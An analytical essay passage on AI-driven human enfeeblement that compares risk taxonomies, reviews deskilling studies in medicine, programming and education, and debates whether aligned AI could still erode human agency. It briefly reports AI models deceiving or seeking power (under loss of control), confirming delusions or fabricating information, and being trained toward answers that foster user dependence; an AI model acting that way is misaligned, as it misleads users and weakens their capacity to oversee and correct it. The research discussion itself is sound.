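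The International AI Safety Report, written for governments by a large group of experts, has recently given the subject more attention. The repository has no entry from the 2025 edition in its human-computer interaction domain. The 2026 edition has a section on human autonomy, which it classes as a systemic risk alongside AI's effects on jobs. The section discusses automation bias together with the weakening of critical thinking, and also covers AI companions. Most of it is about effects on individual users, even though the heading is about society.

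Developers can voluntarily use the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI law. It names four systemic risks that the makers of the most advanced models must assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Loss of control, which seems the closest to enfeeblement, means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The code associates it with the model's own behaviour, such as deception or power-seeking, though the definition might also cover a society that couldn't manage without its AI. Companies must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to society as a whole, so they could add enfeeblement themselves.

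In EU law, a "systemic risk" is a large-scale risk from the most capable models, and a single model could pose one by helping someone build a weapon. CeSIA instead uses "systemic" for harm that many systems can cause together even when each works correctly. It compares this to the 2008 financial crisis, which grew out of many institutions' decisions rather than any one bank's. Enfeeblement fits CeSIA's meaning much better, so readers looking for it in a list of "systemic risks" need to know which meaning the list uses.

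| Scheme | Its name for the risk | Who is harmed | How severe it is | Must the AI be at fault? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critch and Krueger | Human enfeeblement (Type 2c) | The species | Makes extinction more likely | No |
| Slattery and colleagues, 5.1 | Overreliance and unsafe use | Mainly users | Not rated | No, but users must expect too much of it or depend on it |
| Slattery and colleagues, 5.2 | Loss of human agency and autonomy | Users and the wider population | Not rated | No |
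| NIST profile | Human-AI configuration | Mainly users | Not rated | No, but users must misjudge it or become attached to it |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Risks to human autonomy | Mainly users | Not rated | No |
| EU code of practice | None (loss of control is nearest) | Society | Large-scale by definition | Generally yes, for loss of control |
| *The AI Risk Spectrum* | Enfeeblement | Users, then society | Possibly irreversible | No |

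None of these schemes treats an organization as the main victim. Organizations appear mostly as adopters of automation, under pressure to cut costs or keep up with competitors. But a grid company that can no longer check its own AI's work has a serious problem long before humanity as a whole does.

### A navigation app that never errs

Engineers can reduce overreliance by persuading people to trust a system less or by making the system better. Enfeeblement can happen even when that trust is justified. Someone who rightly relies on an excellent navigation app may never learn the roads because the app works so well.

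Suppose a driver makes 500 trips a year with a navigation app. These invented figures show what might happen as the app improves.

| How often the app is wrong | Wrong routes a year | Wrong routes she notices | Wrong routes she follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trip in 20 | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| 1 trip in 50 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 1 trip in 5,000 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first navigation app is wrong so often that the driver watches the road signs and keeps a rough map of the town in her head. The second makes fewer mistakes, but she has stopped paying much attention, so she follows more wrong routes than before. Overreliance can therefore increase at first as the apps improve. With the third app she takes one wrong route every ten years, and with the fourth she never does. Overreliance has disappeared by then, but without mistakes to catch, she no longer has that reason to learn her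 way around.

Even an app that never errs can't help her when her phone is dead. It also finds the best route only by the standard someone has given it, such as the shortest journey time. If residents would rather keep traffic away from a school, someone has to know the streets well enough to notice the problem and ask for a different standard.

The app could also get worse, for example if a new owner started sending drivers past shops that pay for the traffic. A driver who knew the town would soon become suspicious, but one who had forgotten it would go on trusting the app. *The AI Risk Spectrum* makes a similar point about financial planning and career decisions, where people who leave the work to AI may lose the ability to recognize a bad recommendation. Trust that was justified at first can therefore become overreliance as people lose the skill to judge what they are told.

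The driver is deskilled rather than enfeebled, because society can manage if she can't read a map. It would be more serious if mapmakers and traffic engineers lost their knowledge too, and if the same thing happened in medicine, electricity and law. A reliable app also doesn't force anyone to forget the roads, since people who enjoy exploring can switch it off. The example therefore shows only that better AI could eliminate overreliance without preventing enfeeblement. Experiments are needed to find out how much skill people actually lose.

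### One category or two

*The AI Risk Spectrum* puts overreliance and enfeeblement in the same category, and there are good reasons to do so. The two often look identical from outside. If an operator presses "accept" without reading the advice, an observer who doesn't know how good the advice is can't tell whether the operator is trusting a poor system too much or a good one about the right amount. One can also lead to the other, as with the driver whose app changes owners. A combined category includes these mixed cases, and keeping people in the habit of checking an AI's answers might help with both.

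The main disadvantage of combining the two is that the obvious remedy for overreliance does nothing for enfeeblement. A company could reduce overreliance by making its AI more accurate, or by having it display its confidence level so that users know when to check. If the company cut the error rate from 1 in 20 to 1 in 5,000, it could fairly report a great improvement under the combined category, even though its users might have lost their last practical reason to keep learning.

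Overreliance and lost skill need different tests. A researcher can measure overreliance by giving people some wrong answers from an AI and counting how many they accept. To measure lost skill, the researcher has to test people without the AI. People who do well on the first test could still fail the second, for example if they can spot a bad plan but can no longer write a good one.

Combining them also confuses the explanation. *The AI Risk Spectrum* traces enfeeblement to individually rational choices, but its example of overreliance is someone who turns to a chatbot for therapy during a crisis because they have formed a connection with it. Better information might have corrected that person's misjudgment of the chatbot, but it would not have helped the driver in the same way, because she already knew that her app was excellent. An explanation of enfeeblement has to show how people can judge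 each choice correctly and still end up with an outcome they didn't want.

Slattery and colleagues avoid most of these problems by giving overreliance and loss of agency separate subdomains. They still keep both under human-computer interaction, a heading they took from Weidinger and colleagues, whose three documents in the repository all have an entry for overreliance but none for loss of agency. The heading fits a person talking to a chatbot, but it doesn't fit organizations that hand control to AI to stay competitive, which the loss of agency subdomain (5.2) also covers. Competitive pressure and the devaluation of human work each have their own subdomain in the socioeconomic domain. Gradual disempowerment would fall partly under all of these, so anyone who looked only at 5.2 would miss much of the argument for it.

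### Rules that protect only users

Suppose a regulator's list of AI risks includes overreliance by users but not enfeeblement. The regulator might require warnings about the AI's limits and evidence that users understand them. Every operator in the country's control rooms might know exactly how often the AI is wrong and trust it accordingly, so the regulator would find no overreliance. Yet the country might have nobody left who could run a grid by hand. The regulator would miss this by assessing operators one at a time, because it doesn't matter much whether any particular operator has the skill as long as enough of them do.

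The people harmed may not be users of the AI. When nobody can restart the grid, households lose their heating whether or not they have ever used the AI. Young people who would have become engineers lose the chance to learn the work, even if they have never used the system that now does it. A rule about how an AI system treats its users does little to protect either group.

Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could match their methods to the causes of risks. They might require training where human decisions are responsible and set technical standards where AI systems are. But half of the loss-of-agency risks aren't clearly caused by either, and both methods could fail to prevent enfeeblement even when regulators apply them well. Technical standards would make the AI more reliable, and training about its limits would correct people's trust in it, but operators would also need training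 in how to do the work themselves.

Adding enfeeblement to the EU code would not solve this problem by itself, because the code is for companies that develop models. A developer can test whether its model deceives people, but it probably doesn't know how many people in Portugal can still restart a power grid, while an electricity regulator can find out. The North American rule that requires grid coordinators to train their operators every year takes roughly this approach, since it concerns people's skills rather than their software.

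However, if each regulator monitors only its own field, a society could become unable to run its power stations, hospitals and courts without AI while every regulator considered the decline it saw manageable. Someone would have to look at all these fields together, as Critch and Krueger suggest when they call for societies to monitor human abilities in general.

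## What studies show about AI use and human skill

Writers on enfeeblement generally assume that people lose abilities when they hand work over to AI. Researchers have tested this by taking the AI away from doctors, programmers and students, usually within months of introducing it and often within an hour.

### Endoscopists with the AI switched off

The most discussed field study, published by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology* in 2025, looked at experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The AI marks possible growths on the screen. Doctors are looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and a common measure of their skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before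 the centres adopted it with those done without AI in the three months after.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that 19 doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 unassisted examinations before AI was introduced and in 22.4 per cent of 648 unassisted examinations afterwards. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

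Something other than AI could still explain the drop in the detection rate, because the study had no comparison group of centres that didn't use AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the published objections. The patients examined before and after AI was introduced differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find, and the researchers didn't report how long the doctors spent looking. The doctors also didn't find significantly fewer adenomas per examination or advanced growths, which would be odd if their skills had declined.

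A Norwegian trial did not find that doctors became worse at detecting polyps after using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The share of examinations in which experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres fell from 28.3 per cent before AI to 27.2 per cent after its removal. Among inexperienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent. Neither change was statistically significant.

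This result is reassuring but not conclusive. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12, which is consistent with a fall to roughly 23 per cent, almost as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase, and any improvement from that could have hidden a loss. Three of the seven also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase.

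The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary and disappear after the AI is removed. If so, the Polish doctors had perhaps got used to looking less carefully, which is easier to correct than losing the ability to recognise an adenoma.

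Other colonoscopy studies are consistent with the Norwegian one. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection rates without AI did not fall after it was introduced, though the doctors were also gaining experience during the study. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that training with AI improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies. But their study was retrospective and covered only six doctors, so differences between them could easily explain the result.

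### Programmers learning something new

The Polish doctors may have been losing a skill they already had. The best evidence on people still learning a skill is a randomized trial reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). In the trial, 52 programmers worked on two tasks using Trio, a package of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half had a chat assistant that could write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

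*When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on AI use and human skill, reports that programmers who had used AI scored about 50 per cent on average, compared with 67 per cent for those who had not. The difference was about three-quarters of a standard deviation (Cohen's *d* = 0.74). The AI users didn't finish significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

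The gap was widest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing errors in code). Shen and Tamkin suggest this is because AI users ran into fewer errors, which is plausible, since a good assistant prevents many of the mistakes that people learn from. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to work out what had gone wrong, while the typical AI user ran into one.

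How the programmers used the AI seems to have mattered a great deal. Shen and Tamkin used screen recordings to sort the AI users into six patterns. In three of them, programmers let the AI write or repair the code, and average quiz scores ranged from 24 to 39 per cent. In the other three, they asked for explanations or asked only conceptual questions, and averages ranged from 65 to 86 per cent, which was similar to or better than the average for programmers working without AI. But each pattern contained only two to seven people, and they chose how to use the AI themselves, so those who asked for explanations may simply have cared more about understanding.

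The trial's main weakness is that it lasted only about an hour. The programmers were also paid a flat fee and told to work as fast as they could. Someone who needed Trio for a job might have caught up within a week. Shen and Tamkin acknowledge that skills ideally form over months or years and call for studies of that length. They also expect newer coding agents, which do more of the work unprompted, to leave people with even less knowledge.

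*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for that expectation. Students who built a small web game with an agent understood their own code much less well than students who used a chatbot that made them write the code themselves (*d* above 0.8), yet users still preferred agents. The trial had no group without AI, and it tested students' understanding of one program rather than their programming ability.

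### Fractions and essays

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of experiments, with 1,222 participants. In the most careful experiment, 585 people worked through fraction problems with or without an AI model that gave correct answers on request. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. People who had used AI solved 71 per cent of these, compared with 77 per cent for those who had not (*d* = −0.20).

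An earlier version of the experiment produced a much bigger gap, 57 against 74 per cent, but Liu and colleagues point out a flaw in it. They had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems. This removed weak participants from the group without AI, while equally weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying the AI's answers. The later experiment based exclusions on a test taken before participants had access to the AI, and the gap shrank by about two-thirds.

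As in the programming trial, the damage was concentrated among people who let the AI do the work. The 61 per cent who said they mainly asked for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76 per cent, and those who ignored the AI solved 89 per cent.

The AI users had probably missed the practice that everyone else was getting, or lost interest when the help disappeared, since adults are unlikely to forget fractions in a quarter of an hour. Liu and colleagues favour the second kind of explanation, that instant answers make people less willing to persist. In the earlier experiment, AI users skipped more of the final problems (20 against 11 per cent), but in the later one the difference was small and not significant. Nobody's pay depended on getting the answers right, so the experiments can't show whether people would also give up when something important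 was at stake.

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Kosmyna and colleagues, is weaker evidence. According to *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), 54 students wrote essays over four sessions with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help, while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. Students who had more help showed weaker connectivity between brain regions. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper on a tool for reflecting on one's own AI use, reports that the ChatGPT users also felt less ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written.

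Less brain activity during easier work is unsurprising and isn't a loss of skill. The more relevant finding is that ChatGPT users stayed less engaged when they later had to write without it. But *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes that only 18 students remained by that session. In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) criticize the small sample, the analysis of the brain recordings, inconsistencies in the reported results and a lack of transparency about procedures, and recommend interpreting some of the results more conservatively.

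AI doesn't always reduce mental effort. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) reports an experiment with 20 software developers. Their reaction times on a side task were 11.2 per cent slower when they used AI to understand code, which indicates a heavier mental load. The extra load continued into a test without AI. That test was too easy to show whether using AI had affected how well they understood the code.

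### Trials that found no harm

Some trials have found that people do better after using AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports a supervised experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to an assistant raised scores on a later test, taken without it, by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. Participants who had used the assistant to explain concepts gained the most, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access to it. In another trial, by Fan and colleagues, 117 students wrote better essays with ChatGPT but did not learn more or less than students who had other kinds of support or none.

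*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), a randomized experiment, also found that some of the benefit of using AI carried over to an exercise without it. It found no sign of harm among either more or less educated participants. The paper avoids calling the result learning because the exercise came immediately after the main task and didn't require participants to apply the same skills to a new task.

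These findings are compatible with the negative ones if AI's effect on skill depends on whether people still do the thinking. A child learns more from a tutor who explains fractions than from a friend who hands over the answers. Consistent with this, Bastani and colleagues found in a high-school mathematics trial that unrestricted AI harmed students' later unaided work, while a version designed as a tutor largely avoided the harm.

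Evidence over longer periods is more limited. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study by Rani and colleagues in which people's accuracy immediately after using AI declined over several weeks, but the study had no comparison group without AI. *PAUSE* mentions a much larger analysis, which covered 3.2 million exchanges with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent far less time on problems AI could do for them, and they did worse on those topics in later supervised tests. This is the most worrying long-term result because the loss lasted. However, the analysis is observational, and it concerns students avoiding practice, which they also did before AI.

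### Claude users who hand over their judgement

Enfeeblement also includes the loss of judgement and will, which a quiz can't measure. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a related problem in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week of December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

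In one example from Sharma and colleagues, someone who wants to protect a forest but is short of time asks an AI to write a public comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment misrepresents their view, they have been disempowered in this sense, even though they could have written a good one. The definition concerns what happens to people rather than what they are able to do. Sharma and colleagues say explicitly that deskilling is not necessarily disempowering, such as when people can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS.

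Since a transcript rarely reveals a person's values, the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Another Claude model rated each relevant conversation from "none" to "severe" on three scales:

- *Reality distortion.* In severe cases, the AI confirms a delusion or makes up information.
- *Value judgement distortion.* In severe cases, the user systematically leaves moral judgements to the AI.
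- *Action distortion.* In severe cases, the user hands over many decisions in different parts of life.

Severe cases were rare. Reality distortion was the most common, at 0.076 per cent of conversations (about one in 1,300). The other two were rarer, but each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, the researchers' illustrative figure, there would be about 76,000 severe cases of potential reality distortion. When moderate cases are included, the combined rate for all three scales was about 8 per cent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but under 1 per cent in those about software development.

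The researchers found signs of actual harm in fewer cases, 0.048 per cent for distorted beliefs and 0.018 per cent for distorted actions. Some users sent messages drafted by Claude and later regretted it. The percentages are probably too low, because people who regret following an AI's advice don't necessarily go back and tell it.

In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. An AI that learned from such ratings could learn to encourage dependence. Russell's machines would face the same difficulty with present preferences. However, users gave these ratings soon after the conversations, so they don't measure what people thought a month later. Sharma and colleagues also found that moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late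 2025, but they couldn't tell whether the AI, the users or the kind of people leaving ratings had changed.

The study examined conversations one at a time, so it can't show whether anyone became less capable. Someone who asks Claude what to say to a partner may have been asking for a year or may never ask again.

### How much work people now delegate

If delegation erodes skill, the amount people delegate matters, and in software that amount has grown quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. One employee said they had not written any code themselves for about five months.

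Anthropic reports these figures about its own product, and no outsider is required to confirm them. It counts the lines merged into production that it can attribute to Claude. It considers this count conservative because it misses some of Claude's work and because the remaining lines include automatically generated code that no person wrote. It also warns that counting lines measures quantity rather than quality.

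Even an accurate figure would measure how much work people delegate to AI, not how much skill they have lost. Anthropic says that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80 per cent of that, the other 20 per cent would be 1.6 times as much as the engineer merged in 2024. Given what that 20 per cent includes, people are surely writing less by hand than this suggests. But AI's share of the work can rise steeply without people's practice falling as much.

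The kind of practice has changed, though, because Anthropic's engineers now mostly direct Claude and review its output. Human review has become a bottleneck. Reviewers have to recognize mistakes, and the AI users in Shen and Tamkin's trial fell furthest behind in debugging. Another employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." A test of what the engineers can do without Claude would be more informative than the percentage, but Anthropic doesn't report one.

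### The study that nobody has done

Most of this research measures individuals over minutes to weeks, as *When AI performs, what remains?* points out, and conclusions about organizations are largely inferred. Claims about enfeeblement, however, concern whole societies over decades. None of the studies here tests whether people stop passing on knowledge, become unable to govern the systems they rely on, or can't recover.

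Studies of individual skill can't by themselves show whether a society is losing capability. Every doctor in a country could become slightly worse at finding adenomas without threatening the country's ability to run hospitals. A society can also become more vulnerable while individuals keep their skills. In the first years of the imagined grid control room, a researcher who tested the veterans might find their skills almost intact, but would miss that they had no one to teach. Software researchers have started to study teams, which fall between individuals and society. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* describes work by Storey on the erosion of a team's shared understanding of its own system, which could happen even if each programmer remained competent.

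A study to test the larger claims would need to last at least one working generation. For example, a country with 40 grid control rooms could introduce AI in a few of them each year, in random order, and use the rooms still without it as a comparison. Every year for 20 or 30 years, researchers would test the operators, including each new intake, on a simulator without AI. The tests would include emergencies that hardly ever happen.

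| What enfeeblement requires | What researchers would measure | What would support the worry |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge is not passed on | Unaided scores of each new intake, and how well its members later train others | Each intake does worse than the one before, even with full training |
| People can't govern the system | Whether managers and regulators notice faults that researchers plant in the AI's plans | They notice fewer each decade |
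| People can't recover | How long a control room takes to regain its old scores after it stops using AI | Recovery takes longer with each intake, or never happens |

The Norwegian trial already used a simple version of the last test by removing the AI and continuing to measure. If operators' scores fell over 30 years but always recovered after six months of retraining, the operators would be deskilled, but not irreversibly. Even if a control room's operators never regained their skills, that would be limited evidence about civilization as a whole, which couldn't hire experts from elsewhere as a control room could.

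Such a study would be expensive and would become harder to run as AI spread. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, some after explicit warnings. Researchers who want a baseline for grid operators' skills will have to test the operators before AI arrives.

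## Does enfeeblement threaten even if AI is aligned?

The claim that AI could enfeeble people while doing what they want rests on five premises:

1. Aligned AI will do most tasks better than people.
2. People will therefore delegate most tasks to it.
3. People keep their abilities and knowledge only by doing the tasks themselves.
4. Aligned AI will not stop them from delegating.
5. The resulting loss will be deep and hard to reverse.

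If all five claims are true, people will become enfeebled even if AI is aligned. Most of the dispute is about the fourth, because whether it is true depends on what alignment means, but the others also need some revision.

### Better machines and lost practice

The premise that AI will outperform people at most tasks is a supposition about the future. Krook lists it among his assumptions, while Sienicki and Sienicki do not assume that anyone will build AI with general human abilities and treat arguments that need such AI as conditional. The premise also fits some tasks better than others. An AI might do better voices than a father when reading a bedtime story, but the child wants her father to read it. People may keep many tasks of this kind, but such tasks are rarely part of running essential systems such as a power grid.

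If AI becomes better at a task, people might delegate more of it than they expect to. *When AI performs, what remains?* cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions. A hospital whose AI read scans better than its doctors might therefore get worse results by letting the doctors overrule it, which would be a reason to stop asking them. People still play chess for pleasure, so not everyone will delegate everything, and Jedlička expects people to resist automation. But enfeeblement only requires people to delegate the tasks that society depends on, such as restarting power grids, which few people do for pleasure.

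The premise about practice is too strong. Grid operators could train on a simulator while an AI ran the real grid, and in several of the skill trials, people who asked AI for explanations did as well afterwards as people who had worked without it. Practice doesn't have to be useful work, but until now most people have practised by doing work that somebody wanted done. Once AI does that work, somebody has to arrange and pay for the practice separately. The argument still works with the weaker premise that delegation ends this free practice and people may not replace it.

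The claim that people would lose knowledge permanently is harder to defend if AI is aligned, because aligned AI would teach the lost knowledge to anyone who asked. Sienicki and Sienicki don't count a loss as permanent if there is a realistic means of recovery, and a willing expert teacher seems to be one. Someone who thinks the loss would last has to explain why people wouldn't ask to be taught. One explanation is Russell's tragedy of the commons, and another is that people might stop wanting the skill back.

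### The baker's accounts

Suppose a bakery owner asks her AI assistant to take over the accounts, and it does them better than she did. After ten years, she can no longer tell whether the bakery is making money without asking the assistant.

Suppose someone has an AI assistant do her accounts. If the assistant is aligned with her instructions, it does the accounts because she told it to, and nothing in those instructions requires it to keep her in practice. If it is aligned with her present preferences, it responds to her behavior, so when she stops opening its monthly summaries after a year, it stops sending them. She still delegates the accounts in both cases, so the argument that enfeeblement threatens even if AI is aligned succeeds easily for these two senses of alignment.

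Some current training methods push assistants to satisfy users' present preferences even when developers want something better. Developers often train an assistant to give answers that score highly on a preference model, which learns from people's choices to predict which answers they would prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On prompts written for the test, it sometimes gave the higher score to the answer with more potential to disempower the user. They suggest that the cause may be reliance on short-term preferences, but that it may also be "a robust human desire to defer". If people do want to defer, better data about their preferences would not solve the problem.

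The result changes if the assistant is aligned with her considered preferences. If the baker would, on reflection, want to understand her own finances, an assistant that let her lose that understanding would be misaligned. Her case could not then be an example of aligned AI enfeebling someone. Russell gave much the same reply when he told 80,000 Hours that people don't want enfeeblement in the long run.

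This reply makes the claim false by definition for everyone who would object to enfeeblement on reflection. It describes how an aligned AI would behave but doesn't show that anyone can build one. An opponent could just as easily make the claim true by defining alignment as obedience. The two sides would then disagree about what "alignment" means, but they could still agree about how every actual assistant would treat the baker.

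If competence is part of a good life, an assistant aligned with the baker's wellbeing would similarly hand some of the accounts back to her. It might do this even if she had thought carefully and decided that she would rather bake. Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI that replaces a user's value judgements with its own may disempower her, however good its intentions. So the assistant could protect the baker's skill with money but overrule her about how to spend her time. If wellbeing consists only of pleasure, and she is happier baking, the assistant would keep the accounts.

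The definitions don't settle the case of someone who would agree to depend on AI even after careful thought. Many business owners pay an accountant because they don't want to understand accounts, and few people think this is a disaster. An assistant aligned in any of the first three senses would do the work for such a person, and she would lose the skill. Krook would still count a general loss of autonomy as a harm, since he thinks no reward can make up for it. But he would have to say that even well-informed people can be wrong about this, so his objection would no longer be that AI fails to give people what they want.

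### When the considered view changes too

Considered preferences protect people less if those preferences adapt to dependence. The baker might give up her accounts gradually rather than in one large decision. In the first year she hands over the invoices, which seems sensible on reflection because she is busy. A year later she knows a little less about the business and cares a little less about its finances, so handing over the tax return seems sensible too. An assistant that checked her considered preferences at every step could find that she approved each time, even though she might have been appalled if she had seen the end result at the start.

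The assistant in this story has been aligned with the baker throughout if alignment means serving the considered preferences she has at the time, but it has failed her if her earlier preferences count instead. Giving her more information won't settle which preferences should count, because at sixty she can know exactly what she has lost and not miss it.

*When Autonomy Breaks* compares people who surrender their autonomy to AI with "happy slaves". Defenders of American slavery, such as George Fitzhugh, claimed that enslaved people were happy. Krook contrasts this claim with the account of Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery and wrote that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. This is a poor example of adaptive preferences, because the people Douglass described were not content. It works better as a warning about reports of contentment from those who benefit from making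 them. Slaveholders profited from slavery, and a company that published surveys showing how happy its users were to depend on its AI would profit from that dependence.

Krook also uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea of second-order desires, which are desires about what to desire. The baker may want to leave her accounts alone but wish she took an interest in them. An assistant could give extra weight to that wish. But thirty years of comfortable dependence could change the wish too, so that she no longer minded her lack of interest.

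Some adapted preferences should still count. Most people in cities can't slaughter a pig and don't want to learn, although their great-grandparents might have thought them helpless. Their contentment seems genuine. One difference between them and the baker may be that other people still know how to slaughter pigs, and anyone who wants to learn can find a teacher and a reason to do it. Another possible test is whether people who have lived both ways prefer the dependent life. The baker can judge this for herself because she remembers doing the accounts.

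Her grandchildren could not take the test, because they would have known only one way of life. No one's preferences would have to change for this to happen, since each generation would grow up with a little less to do than the one before and form its preferences accordingly. If the older generation's considered preferences count, the assistant should prepare the children for a competence they may never want. But nobody would be left to object to the loss if only the children's preferences count. This is the hardest case for anyone who hopes that considered preferences will prevent enfeeblement.

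Enfeeblement could also damage people's ability to form considered preferences. Wiblin, in the introduction to his interview with Russell, asked how children who never expect to need a job would become sharp and informed enough to work out what they really want AI to do. An AI can try to estimate what people would want if they were better informed, but the less they know and the less they have reflected, the more that estimate depends on the AI's assumptions rather than on their own views.

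### Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew's simulation

In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) base their case against the usual definitions of alignment mainly on this malleability. Those definitions rest on people's intentions or judgements. The AI researcher Evan Hubinger, for example, defines an aligned agent as one that does nothing people would judge to be bad. Mitelut and colleagues object that such definitions treat people's judgements as fixed, although AI systems will help to shape them. They conclude that superhuman AI aligned only with intent will remove people's power to control their future, and that this will happen "by design rather than accident".

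They define agency as a person's forward-looking ability to choose goals that serve their wellbeing. It requires freedom from domination by other people and the means to achieve those goals. They distinguish agency from the feeling of being in control, which a person could keep after losing real control. The baker might feel completely in charge of her business while the assistant made all the important decisions. Enfeeblement would reduce agency in this sense because skill and knowledge are among the means by which people achieve goals.

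Their formal version adds up the contribution that each of a person's *k* goals makes to their agency at time *t*:

F(t) = f(g₁, t) + f(g₂, t) + … + f(gₖ, t)

To score an action, the AI calculates what each goal would contribute afterwards. Contributions that have stayed the same or grown count in full. Those that have shrunk are multiplied by a penalty, ζ, which can be as severe as minus infinity. The AI considers this score alongside the action's ordinary benefits.

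Suppose a person's three goals contribute 4, 3 and 2 to her agency, for a total of 9. An action would raise the first contribution to 8 and reduce the last to 1, making the plain total 12. The formula as written multiplies what is left of a reduced contribution by a penalty of −5, so the score is 8 + 3 + (−5 × 1) = 6. This is below 9, so on this measure the AI should not act. But if the action reduced the last contribution to 0, the score would be 8 + 3 + (−5 × 0) = 11, so destroying a goal would score higher than damaging it. Multiplying the penalty by the amount lost would fix this.

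Choosing the size of the penalty is a deeper problem. An infinite penalty rules out any loss of options, but almost every choice closes some option. A student who trains as a surgeon gives up her best chance of becoming a concert pianist, and an AI that could never help with such a choice would be useless to her. A finite penalty lets the AI help, but it also lets a large enough benefit outweigh a loss of agency. Mitelut and colleagues wanted to separate agency from other goods to prevent this kind of trade.

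Their simulation has human-like agents who repeatedly choose among four actions. The actions pay off with different probabilities but yield the same reward in the long run, so an agent loses nothing by favouring one or by mixing them. The value of each action drifts at random. An AI then works out the best action for the agent and raises that action's value, with 1/200 of the force of the random drift. The AI knows the agent's values perfectly and has no aims of its own. Within a run of 10,000 steps, the agents end up likely to choose only one action. Much the same happens if the AI keeps using what it knew of the agent's original values.

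Such a small push can matter because the pushes add up, while the random changes mostly cancel out. If the drift is a simple random walk with steps of size 1, 10,000 steps typically move a value about 100 from where it started. Ten thousand pushes of 1/200 in the same direction add up to 50. That is enough to give one action a considerable advantage over three others that started level with it. Once the agent chooses that action more often, the AI has more reason to suggest it again.

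The simulation shows that an AI can narrow people's choices without deceiving them or seeking power. It is much weaker evidence that an aligned AI would do so, because the simulated AI can change how rewarding each action is and nothing in its objective discourages this. The agents also have no preference for keeping their options open. If they did, an AI aligned with their considered preferences would have to take the loss of options into account, and the simulation doesn't test that case. The agents collect far more reward with the AI than without it. Similarly, someone who always orders the same dish because the cook keeps improving it may be right to be pleased, even though there are now fewer dishes she would realistically choose.

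The simulation also doesn't represent skill. The agents don't forget how to perform the three actions they abandon, and they don't depend on one another's knowledge. The simulation is therefore relevant to the worry that AI will shape what people want, but hardly relevant to whether people will lose the ability to run their society. Mitelut and colleagues call their simulations "relatively trivial".

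They also argue that an agent loses power when someone can predict what it will do. This is true of a poker player, whose opponent wants to take her money, but less obviously true of a baker's regular customers, who benefit if the baker can predict what they will buy. Predictability is dangerous when the predictor has different interests or might acquire them later, so the argument depends on a conflict of interest that alignment is supposed to exclude.

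Few people have replied to the paper. A commenter on Mitelut and colleagues' LessWrong summary objected that people typically value agency, so an AI that learned human values would learn to protect it. The reply was that human values are flexible and biology sets no firm limit on how far they can change, so agency should probably stay outside the usual optimization. The commenter is right if people's values don't change and the AI gives enough weight to agency. The reply is stronger over several generations, for the same reason that the baker's grandchildren are a hard case.

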